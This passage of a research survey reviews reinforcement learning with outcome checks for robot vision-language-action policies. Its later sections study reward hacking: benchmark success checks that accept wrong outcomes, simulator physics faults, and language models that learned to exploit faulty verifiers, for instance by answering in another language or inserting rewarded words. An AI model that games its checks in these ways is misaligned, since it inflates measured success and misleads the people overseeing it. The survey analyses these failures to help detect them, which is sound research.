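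Rewarding progress could lead a policy away from the real goal, but Tsao and colleagues prove that this reward doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The proof relies mainly on the idea that if an action was part of a successful episode, the robot can take it again in the same state and still succeed. It uses exact counts of past visits instead of a neural network, and assumes that any action absent from earlier episodes gets the lowest score. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover their experiments, and it applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

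The experiments are still encouraging. On four LIBERO tasks that a pretrained VLA completed 10% to 30% of the time, the new reward roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach 90% success. The team also trained a real arm on three tasks, with a person reporting each success. With the new reward, the arm passed 80% on all three, while training on the outcome alone failed to improve two of them, including opening a drawer. These scores come from only 20 trials each.

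Failures were useful data. When Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the failures in the negative set with successes, the policy learned more slowly. But the discriminator also needs successes to learn from. In tests where an untrained policy started with a 0% success rate, the team supplied 200 demonstrations, and the method did no better than an older one that imitates demonstrations without any outcome reward.

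### Policies that generate actions from noise

GRPO and PPO both need the probability of each action to compute the ratio $\rho$. A policy that chooses among bins provides it directly, but many recent VLAs use diffusion or flow matching, which start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk of actions over several denoising steps. In flow matching, the network predicts a direction $v$ at each step, and the chunk $A$ moves a short distance $\delta$ that way:

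$$A_{\text{next}} = A + v(A, o)\,\delta,$$

where $o$ is the observation. After the first random draw, nothing further is left to chance. To find the probability of the finished chunk, one would have to track how the whole process stretches and compresses the space of possible starting noise. *FlowRL* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls the exact calculation intractable.

A common solution is to add a little random noise at every denoising step. Each step then follows a bell curve around the network's prediction, for which the probability is easy to compute. If the step produced $x$, the old and new networks predicted $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio is

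$$\rho = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2-\lVert x-\mu_{\text{new}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a single number with $x = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, moving the prediction from 0 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 1.10. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the same change gives 4.5, far past the clipping limit. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results on LIBERO, where training at the lowest noise setting was unstable and success reached only 73.1%. The policy failed more often during early practice at the highest setting, but eventually reached 98.1%.

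Chen and colleagues tested two versions of this approach. Flow-SDE corrects the direction of each step so that the added noise doesn't change the overall distribution of actions. Flow-Noise trains a small network to set the amount of noise and discards it after training. The two performed about equally well.

Treating each denoising step as a decision makes credit assignment harder. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes ten denoising steps per chunk, so an attempt with 40 chunks would become a chain of 400 random choices. Chen and colleagues shortened the chain by adding noise at only one randomly chosen step per chunk, which doubled training speed.

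Yi and colleagues avoid the probability altogether. Their method adds noise to an action the robot took and measures how well the network predicts the way back to it. A lower error suggests that the policy is more likely to produce that action, so they use

$$\rho \approx \exp(\text{old error} - \text{new error}).$$

An error that falls from 0.30 to 0.20 gives a ratio of about 1.11. On five manipulation tasks, this method learned faster than two versions of the denoising-step method, which often failed when the starting policy succeeded only about 10% of the time. Yi and colleagues tested small policies and used their own implementation of the denoising-step method. The comparison may not hold for VLAs with billions of parameters, where Chen and colleagues made the denoising-step method work.

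Other researchers change the policy itself or train a second one alongside it. *PrT-Flow* (2026) redesigns the policy so that it gives the probability of the final action directly. In most of their experiments, Tsao and colleagues left the pretrained policy unchanged and trained a small second policy to choose the pretrained policy's starting noise. This second policy can be an ordinary one, but it can only select from behaviour that the pretrained policy can already produce.

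Even when training updates the action network itself, much of the improvement may come from fairly simple changes. In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the small modules that supply the network with the current denoising step but receive no information about the image or the instruction. In one model, reinforcement learning had raised success on ManiSkill from 42.2% to 89.1%. Keeping only the changes to these modules gave 87.5% success, while keeping only the changes to the rest of the action network gave 49.4%. In another model, the changes to these modules alone preserved less than a fifth of the gain.

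## Results against supervised training in simulation

Researchers measure what practice with a 0-or-1 reward adds to demonstrations by training a policy on demonstrations, letting it practise in a simulator, and comparing its success rates before and after the practice. Li and colleagues did this on three benchmarks with SimpleVLA-RL (ICLR 2026). Their policy was a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained it first with SFT on each benchmark's demonstrations, then with GRPO without further demonstrations.

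### What SimpleVLA-RL gained

| Benchmark | Demonstrations per task | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four suites | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, four suites | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Long only | 50 | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO-Long only | 1 | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| RoboTwin 1.0, four tasks | 50 | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 1,000 | 38.3% | 68.8% |

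The runs with one demonstration per task are the best evidence that practice can replace demonstrations. With ten demonstrations per suite, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged a 96.9% success rate, while SFT on all 500 demonstrations averaged 91.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate most on LIBERO-Long, the suite of long tasks, where the starting rate was 17.1% according to the paper's text and 17.3% according to its results table.

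The gain on RoboTwin 2.0 is harder to count as a saving in demonstrations, because the policy had already learned from 1,000 per task, or 12,000 in all. RoboTwin's software generates demonstrations automatically, so these took little human work, but a team without such a generator would have to record them.

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, which allows a direct comparison between practice and more demonstrations. SFT on 1,000 demonstrations per task without practice averaged 28.2%, slightly better than the 25.4% from 100 demonstrations followed by practice. With both 1,000 demonstrations and practice, the average was 50.4%. Results varied widely between tasks. For moving a can to a pot, 100 demonstrations and practice gave 51.6%, compared with 28.1% from 1,000 demonstrations alone. For picking up two bottles, which the policy almost never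 managed at first, 1,000 demonstrations alone did far better than 100 demonstrations and practice.

The SFT baseline could also have been stronger. The official OpenVLA-OFT uses a second image from a wrist camera, which Li and colleagues left out to speed up training and inference. Reinforcement learning may have made up for some of the information that the missing camera would have provided.

### Held-out tasks and a real robot

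Li and colleagues next tested whether practice on some tasks helps with others. In three LIBERO suites, they trained on nine tasks and tested on the tenth, with three different choices of the tenth task per suite. SFT used 450 demonstrations of the nine tasks, and reinforcement learning used 450 starting scenes. Both passed 90% on the tasks they trained on, but they differed on the held-out ones:

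- On LIBERO-Goal, SFT fell to 0% on all three held-out tasks almost immediately. Reinforcement learning gained 5 to 15 points.
- On LIBERO-Object, SFT improved one task, from 57.8% to 74.6%, and failed on the other two. Reinforcement learning improved all three, by as much as 36.5 points.
- On LIBERO-Spatial, SFT lost 10 points on one task and failed completely on the others. Reinforcement learning improved all three, one of them from 43.3% to 71.8%.

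Both methods started from the policy that had seen one demonstration of every task, including the held-out ones, because without any LIBERO demonstrations it never succeeded. When SFT fell to 0% on a held-out task, it had therefore forgotten something it had learned. Keeping the tenth task's single demonstration in the training data might have prevented much of this forgetting. Reinforcement learning's gains are more informative, since the policy improved on tasks it was not practising.

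The team trained only in simulation, then tested two physical arms on four tasks, with 50 trials each. Average success rose from 17.5% after SFT to 38.5% after reinforcement learning. The success rate for picking up a bottle, which falls over if the gripper is slightly misaligned, rose from 0% to 14%.

Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real arms. The rates for stacking bowls were close, at 75.8% in the simulated benchmark and 70% in reality, but for placing an empty cup they were 94.2% and 10%. (The paper's text lists handing over a block instead of the cup task, but the simulated rate for that task, 57.8%, is also far above 10%.) The training clearly helped on the real arms, but more than 60% of the attempts still failed.

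Zang and colleagues ran a smaller real-world test for RLinf-VLA, in which an arm had to close a drawer. The SFT policy, trained on 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. So did the policy trained further with reinforcement learning in simulation, which pushed the drawer directly. The SFT policy copied habits of the human operators, such as rotating the gripper before pushing, and sometimes almost stopped. Ten attempts are too few to detect anything but a very large difference in success rate.

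### Pushcut

In every demonstration of RoboTwin 2.0's can-and-pot task, the robot grasps the can, moves it and sets it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in the tasks that require placing one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut. They compare it to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1's training, when the language model began to re-examine its reasoning.

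This can reasonably be called a discovery, because no demonstration showed the policy how to push, and pushing avoids the risk of dropping the can.

However, a demonstration can reflect requirements that the check omits. A person might lift a can because it is open and full, or because the table scratches easily. Whether pushing works on a real robot also depends on how realistic the simulated friction is, and the real-robot trials included none of the tasks in which the policy learned to push. Pushcut solves the task as the check defines it, so it is a deviation only if the user cares how the can gets there. In that case, the check should require the robot to lift it.

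### Which kinds of generalization improve

Other reinforcement learning results vary more than SimpleVLA-RL's suggest. *VLA-RL* used PPO on the original OpenVLA and raised average success on 40 LIBERO tasks from 76.5% to 81.0% in 48 GPU-hours. Its reward combined the simulator's success check with a learned model's estimate of progress, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of outcome checks. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policy started at 84.7% and reached 90.2% with both rewards, but only 85.8% with the outcome reward alone. Training settings mattered even more. Without a warm-up phase for the critic, success fell to 80.0%, below the starting point, and a learning rate ten times higher reduced it to 0.2%.

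The paper credits reinforcement learning with making the policy more robust, because the robot's practice actions covered a wider range than the demonstrations did. But training sampled actions at a raised temperature, which widens their range whether or not the policy becomes more robust. Testing the policy in changed scenes would give better evidence, though the paper's experiments do not include such a test.

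Zang and colleagues tested OpenVLA on ManiSkill tasks before and after PPO training, both in familiar conditions and after changing what the robot saw, its instructions and the conditions for its movements. Success rose from 39.1% to 81.9% in the unfamiliar conditions and from 53.9% to 96.1% in the familiar ones, so the gap barely changed, from 14.8 points to 14.2. For OpenVLA-OFT, both rates also rose sharply, but the gap doubled from about 10 points to 21. Training made both policies much better in unfamiliar conditions but didn't make them less sensitive to the change. These comparisons are with the starting policies, so they don't show whether more demonstrations would have helped as much.

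Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, made that comparison. They trained OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks with either SFT or PPO and tested three kinds of change separately:

| What changed | Reinforcement learning compared with SFT |
|---|---|
| Vision, such as unfamiliar surfaces and textures | About the same |
| Semantics, such as unfamiliar objects and instructions | Better |
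| Execution, such as different starting positions | Much better |

This pattern fits the compounding-error explanation. During practice, the arm reaches awkward positions through its own mistakes and gets a reward only if it recovers. It doesn't see new textures unless someone adds them to the simulator, so practice is less likely to make its vision more robust.

More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, SFT stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables. But a motion-planning program had produced the demonstrations, and a planner that rarely makes mistakes produces few examples of recovering from them. Human corrections of the policy's own errors, as in DAgger, might have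 narrowed the gap.

Results on visual robustness were different for vision-language models that answer in text. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), a model learned an arithmetic card game with black suits and was tested on red ones. Its success rate on the test rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 13.7% with SFT. On a navigation task with changed visuals, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT. Whether reinforcement learning improves visual robustness may therefore depend heavily on the task and the type of visual change.

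### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

Success rates on LIBERO are now too high to distinguish the best policies. At a true success rate of 99%, a test of 500 attempts has a margin of error of almost ±1 percentage point. The gap between RLinf-VLA's 98.1% and SimpleVLA-RL's 99.1% is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, especially since RLinf-VLA trained one policy on all 130 tasks. RoboTwin 2.0 leaves more room for policies to differ. On the six tasks that both projects tested, RLinf-VLA's policies started lower but averaged 84.6% after training, compared with 72.2% for SimpleVLA-RL's, so how a team implements the training can evidently matter a great deal.

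A more serious problem is that LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this for LIBERO-Object, where the robot must pick up a named object. In six of the ten tasks, the object starts in the same position in all 50 test scenes, and in the other four its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm. Every test position lies within 4.8 mm of a starting position in the demonstrations.

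Ide and colleagues then moved the object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only the positions where a separate policy usually succeeded, to make sure the task was still possible. π0.5 dropped from a standard score of 98.2% to 89.5%, while X-VLA dropped from 97.8% to 22.1%. In one task, moving the object by 8 cm took X-VLA from succeeding every time to failing every time.

These differences can also grow without affecting the standard score. Fine-tuning π0.5 on extra demonstrations of one task left its score on the standard scenes at 100%, but reduced its success with the object moved from 93.3% to 34.7%. This is evidence against SFT on a narrow set of scenes. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on the same scenes would avoid the problem.

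A setting that involves no training can change success rates as much as reinforcement learning does. By default, π0.5 executes 50 actions before it observes the scene again. Reducing this to 10 raised its standard score on LIBERO-Object from 85.7% to 98.2%, and its success with moved objects from 40.2% to 89.5%. Training methods therefore need to be compared at the same setting or across several.

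### Results on perturbed versions of LIBERO

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) modifies the LIBERO benchmark by changing the objects, their positions, the instructions or the task. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO lost most of their score when the positions or tasks changed. On LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, and π0.5 scored 38%.

An average over all these changes can hide near-total failure on some of them. *RageVLA* (2026) compiles results in which X-VLA averaged 46%. It scored about 88% when only the objects' appearance or the wording changed, and about 4% when the layout or the task changed. A policy can pass the first kind of test by replaying movements it saw in training.

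These policies come close to replaying their training data. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 381 attempts by π0.5 under targeted changes. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a task from its training data or a mixture of such tasks, and only 4% were incoherent. For example, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, it could pick up the bowl and place it there smoothly, as in a demonstration. The policy did use its cameras, since the gripper followed when the researchers shifted the object it was reaching for by 10 cm. But it had not learned to work out from the instruction and the scene together which object to reach for.

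The cause that Chen and colleagues identify also applies to reinforcement learning. If an instruction always comes with the same layout, a policy that memorises one movement per instruction fits the demonstrations perfectly, and it would also earn a reward of 1 from an outcome check every time. It would lose reward only if the practice scenes required different movements for the same instruction. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of this kind and changed the training objective to match, and success on a real arm with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. They used no reinforcement learning, which suggests that the variety of scenes matters at least as much as the training method.

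*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports smaller drops on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the lighting and the camera position. OpenVLA-OFT, the model family that Li and colleagues used, scored 67.9% on the spatial suite, while π0.5 has a published average of 85.7% across all suites. But Ide and colleagues found a flaw in LIBERO-Plus too. Its software adds stray text, such as camera settings, to 84.7% of the instructions. Removing this text raised success by up to 51.7 percentage points for two small models, but by no more than 8.2 points for eight others.

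These tests mostly cover policies that learned from demonstrations, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning helps. One exception is RIPT-VLA, which was trained with reinforcement learning after SFT and appears in a LIBERO-Plus comparison in *PermVLA* (2026). *PermVLA* attributes RIPT-VLA's robustness to large-scale pretraining and later training together, so the separate contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown.

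### Unequal amounts of training

In most of these comparisons, reinforcement learning gets far more experience than SFT. Li and colleagues' published settings suggest 64 groups of 8 rollouts per update, and their LIBERO-Long runs lasted about 300 updates. That comes to roughly 150,000 rollouts, compared with 500 demonstrations for the SFT policy. Training took one to two days on eight GPUs for LIBERO with one demonstration per task, and 12 to 24 hours for each RoboTwin task.

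The controlled study has the same imbalance. gen-robot's model release page, *VLA-RL-Study*, reports about 1.5 million simulator steps for reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between robustness and much more resource-intensive training.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team that wants to save human work can reasonably use ten demonstrations and two days of computing instead of 500 demonstrations. But the results can't show that a model learns more from the same amount of experience through reinforcement learning than through supervised training. A fairer test might use the same amount of computing to generate varied demonstrations and train on the successful ones.

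### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. For language models, they often test this by allowing several attempts per problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%. With 64 attempts, however, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost always solves the first and never solves the second.

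*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reviews the evidence from language models. On the sceptical side, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models' advantage over the original model often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. Systems that add knowledge through SFT before applying RLVR, including one by Ma and colleagues (2026), typically beat reinforcement learning alone. These results suggest that RLVR mainly selects among what the model has already learned.

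By contrast, ProRL (2025) trained for much longer and reported solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not find. Its largest gains came where the original model had struggled. Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on variations of its problems and also reported gains that sampling alone could hardly reproduce. Both effects seem real, and which one dominates probably depends on how long the training lasts, how varied the problems are and what the model knew beforehand.

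Most of the robot evidence fits the sceptical account. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a policy that never succeeded learned nothing from practice. Their LIBERO-Long policy started with a success rate of about 17%. If that rate applied to every starting scene, the policy would already have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Oh and colleagues found that much of one policy's gain came from small modules with no access to the image or instruction, which also suggests that training adjusted existing skills.

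Pushcut is the best evidence for a new ability, since no demonstration in the task data showed pushing. But OpenVLA was pretrained on many robot datasets, some of which may have included pushing, and a failed grasp could push the can by accident. Running the starting policy several thousand times on the can task would show whether that policy ever succeeds by pushing.

The distinction matters less for a robot than for a language model. A program can generate 64 answers to a mathematics problem and keep one that passes a check, but a robot in a kitchen can't do the same with physical attempts, because failed ones can break things. Reliability at each step can also determine whether a robot can complete a long task. If a task has ten steps and the robot completes each with a probability of 60%, it finishes the whole task in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in about 90%,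 without having learned any new steps.

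## How agents exploit hand-written checks

Most of the simulation experiments described so far used the benchmark's own check both to reward the policy and to grade it afterwards. If that check has a flaw, training can raise the final score without improving what the robot does.

### What counts as reward hacking

The formal definition comes from Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), whom Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, follow. Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ gets from the check, and $J^*(\pi)$ the average it would get from a perfect judge of what the designer wanted. The check is hackable if there are two policies for which

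$$\tilde J(\pi_2) > \tilde J(\pi_1)\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi_2) < J^*(\pi_1).$$

A drawer check with a 1 cm threshold counts an attempt as a success if the drawer moves at least 1 cm. Policy 1 opens the drawer properly in 50% of attempts and slips off after 3 cm in another 10%, so the check reports 60% success. Policy 2 opens it properly in 5% of attempts and gives it a short tug that passes the check in the other 95%. Moving from policy 1 to policy 2 raises measured success from 60% to 100% and lowers real success from 50% to 5%. In everyday use, "reward hacking" also covers milder cases, in which the reward rises while real performance merely stops improving.

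A robot can earn an undeserved reward in three ways:

- **The rule accepts a wrong outcome.** The gripper drags the drawer 3 cm and the check calls it open.
- **The simulator permits an impossible action.** The gripper passes through the front of the cabinet and pushes the drawer out from behind. The simulated drawer really is open, but no physical robot could open it that way.
- **The robot satisfies the rule at a cost the rule does not count.** The drawer is open, but the robot has bent the handle or knocked a glass off the cabinet.

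*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists simulator bugs separately from reward hacking. The distinction is useful because improving the reward rule does not fix errors in the simulator's physics.

### Rules that accept the wrong outcome

In a well-known early case, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because its random movements never produced one. The team therefore added partial rewards at every step, giving 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, compared with 1 for the finished stack.

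In one version, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. For example, if a rule measures the height of the brick's underside, flipping the brick raises that point while the brick stays on the table. In another version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

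These exploits came from the partial rewards, not from the check of the final result. Popov and colleagues later found that they didn't need partial rewards if they started attempts at random points along successful attempts. Rewarding only the final result avoids the exploits that partial rewards allow, but the condition used to check that result can still be wrong.

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such errors in the success checks of three current benchmarks. Their tool, SimAudit, uses a language model to compare each task's instruction with the code of its check and propose situations in which the check's result might not match the instruction. The model then writes a program that creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original check on it. A second model, given pictures of the scene but not the code, judges whether the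 robot has done what the instruction asked.

From 568 proposals for 142 tasks, the tool confirmed 61 errors in 49 tasks. Two human annotators agreed with every one.

| Benchmark | Wrong outcomes accepted | Valid outcomes rejected | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | The check reads the command sent to the gripper, not the gripper's actual state |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | The accepted region is too large or a condition is missing |
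| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | The check requires something that the instruction doesn't mention |

One RoboTwin task is to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check passes as soon as the robot sends the command to open the gripper, even if the mouse is still between its fingers 21 cm above the stand. In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup. The tool probably missed some errors, since it found problems in 11 RoboDojo tasks and Huang and colleagues found 20 when they reviewed the same benchmark. The two teams may have applied different standards, though.

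These errors already affect the scores of existing policies. When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same rollouts, π0.5 lost every success it had on a bell-ringing task, because its gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. X-VLA's success rate on that task fell from 95% to 20%, while a third policy, LingBot-VA, kept all its successes. Across the whole RoboTwin test, the repairs changed 3% to 6% of each policy's results and did not change the policies' ranking.

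The audit showed that these checks can be exploited, but it did not train any policy on them, so it is not evidence that a robot has learned to exploit them. Recent cases of robots learning to exploit hand-written rules seem to be rare. Pushcut satisfied its rule in an unexpected way, but the can still ended up in the right place. RoboGPT-R1's plan reward leaves room for padding, but its results do not suggest that the model relied on padding. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) demonstrates hacking more clearly, but its judge is a learned model rather than a hand-written rule.

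Researchers may also be missing cases of exploitation, since they rarely score a trained policy with a second, more accurate check. Li and colleagues and Zang and colleagues both trained on RoboTwin 2.0, so some of their reported gains could come from failures that the benchmark counted as successes. The benchmark could also have affected their results by rejecting successes. For example, its check for picking up two bottles rejects attempts in which the robot lifts both bottles but doesn't bring them to the centre of the table. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' policy so rarely earned a reward on the two-bottle task.

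### Actions that only work in simulation

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, keeping the ones that swam, walked or jumped best. He warned that the creatures would inevitably find any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, even a rounding error. Reinforcement learning is a different algorithm from evolution, but both favor whatever scores well, whether the score comes from a clever movement or a fault in the physics.

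Modern simulators still have such faults. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded every physics step while policies ran on five benchmarks. In one RoboTwin attempt, LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the physics engine, PhysX, falsely detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall and pushed them apart. The can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the check counted the attempt as a failure. Such ejections occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way.

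This fault mostly makes good attempts fail, but it can also make attempts pass when they should have failed. Another 19 of LingBot-VA's attempts on these tasks contained an ejection and still passed, in some cases perhaps because the can landed back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed those 19 with the same actions but a gentler separation, 10 failed. The same change made no difference to 133 attempts without an ejection, so the 10 original successes probably depended on the fault.

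A policy could more easily exploit another fault, in a different benchmark called RoboLab, where objects sometimes stick to a gripper that has already opened. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts as possible cases, and the researchers inspected 20 of these and confirmed the fault in 10. A policy that practised in this simulator might learn to carry a plate without gripping it. Zhou and colleagues tested policies that were already trained, so they could not observe whether training would lead to this. Coding agents have already produced impossible motions that passed an automatic review, as in PyRUA-DataFarm's drum-beating episodes.

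### Counting false positives

Even a check that rarely passes failures can reward more failures than successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the check passes every success and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 980 fail. The check passes all 20 successes and 49 of the failures, so only 20 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or 29%, are real successes.

In general, if $p$ is the real success rate and $f$ the share of failures that pass, the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded is

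$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

| Real success rate | Share of rewards that are deserved, $f$ = 5% | Share of rewards that are deserved, $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

False positives therefore matter most at the start of training, when successes are rare. At a success rate of 2%, the check must accept no more than about one in 440 failures for 90% of the rewards to go to real successes.

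The table treats the false-positive rate $f$ as fixed, but $f$ depends on how a policy fails. If the repaired RoboTwin checks are correct, the figures from Song and colleagues imply that the original checks passed about 8% of π0.5's real failures and about 31% of LingBot-VA's. LingBot-VA fails in only a tenth of its attempts, but many of those failures are of the kind the original checks accept. A rate measured on one policy may therefore be far too low for another, including the policy that training produces.

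### Errors that a policy can repeat

How much harm false positives do depends on whether the policy can produce them on purpose. Suppose the 1,000 attempts consist of 20 real openings, 49 tugs that slip off after 3 cm, and 931 other failures. One check makes random errors and passes any failure with a probability of 5%. Another always passes a tug and rejects every other failure. Both pass 49 failures on average, so they have the same false-positive rate and the same measured success rate of 6.9%. The average reward of each behaviour, minus the overall average of 0.069, is very different:

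| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Random errors | Check that always passes a tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 2% | +0.93 | +0.93 |
| Tugs and slips off | 4.9% | −0.02 | +0.93 |
| Fails in another way | 93.1% | −0.02 | −0.07 |

When the check's errors are random, training makes only real openings more likely. The other check rewards tugs as much as openings, and tugs are about 2.5 times as common. If both behaviours grew in proportion until they made up all the attempts, measured success would be 100% and real success would be 29%.

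Research on language models supports this reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers. When errors are random, they shrink the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers to

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

In theory, the model still learns if $J$ is positive, but more slowly. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a different model collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, and random errors can also lower the final score when training is short or includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

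In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built specific faults into an otherwise correct verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English had the same effect, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other confused the language detector by repeating words.

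Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the correct one, by about training step 50 nearly all wrong answers passed and progress stopped. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", one model stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, which interfered with doing the arithmetic, whereas it could start a response with "Certainly" and still work through the problem.

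Two factors predicted the outcome: how often the model showed the rewarded behaviour before training, and whether that behaviour tended to occur with correct answers. Rare behaviours that occurred with wrong answers usually died out before the model could exploit them. The overall error rate was a poor predictor. A tolerance that accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted errors on both sides, but it led to worse results.

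*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the idea that RLVR tolerates errors well, partly because real rule-based verifiers are deterministic and do not flip rewards at random. The same objection applies to simulated robots, because a rule that reads the simulator's state gives the same result whenever that state recurs. A policy that can reach a wrongly accepted state once can therefore learn to reach it again. On the bell-ringing task, π0.5 already hovers above the bell before any reinforcement learning, which makes this kind of error especially easy to reinforce.

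A repeatable error does not always ruin training, however. In another study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on separate tests. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment like Egashira and colleagues' on a robot, and physical tasks may make some exploits harder to repeat.

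### Costs that the rule does not count

Outcome rewards may encourage rough behaviour, because a check of the drawer does not detect broken objects or danger to people. If a careful approach succeeds 80% of the time and a violent pull succeeds 90% of the time, training will favour the violent pull.

A simple remedy is to make safety part of the definition of success. *SafeDojo* (2026) counts an attempt as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any collision cost. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) similarly reports successes that break a safety rule on existing benchmarks. Using a stricter definition as the reward makes successes rarer. If 10% of attempts succeed but half of those involve a collision, only 5% earn a reward, and the share of groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures falls from 57% to 34%.

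Many projects keep the cost separate from the reward and set a budget for it. Training then tries to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le d.$$

The algorithm usually maximises reward − $\lambda$ × cost, and raises $\lambda$ while the average cost exceeds the budget $d$. Suppose the violent policy earns 0.1 more reward on average, but averages 0.4 collisions per attempt to the careful policy's 0.05. The careful policy scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29.

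Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to VLAs in *SafeVLA*. They first specified the safety requirements, then provoked a variety of unsafe behaviour so that the model would have violations to learn from in training. *SafeVLA* reports that safety costs fell by 83.58% and task performance rose by 3.85% on tasks in which a mobile robot moves around and handles objects. This suggests that much of the unsafe behaviour was unnecessary for the tasks.

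A budget limits only the average. At 0.05 collisions per attempt, a robot may still collide 50 times in 1,000 attempts, which might be acceptable for a cushion but not for a child. The penalty can also make a policy too cautious in situations that pose no danger. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to avoid both problems by training a separate network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the network estimates

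$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

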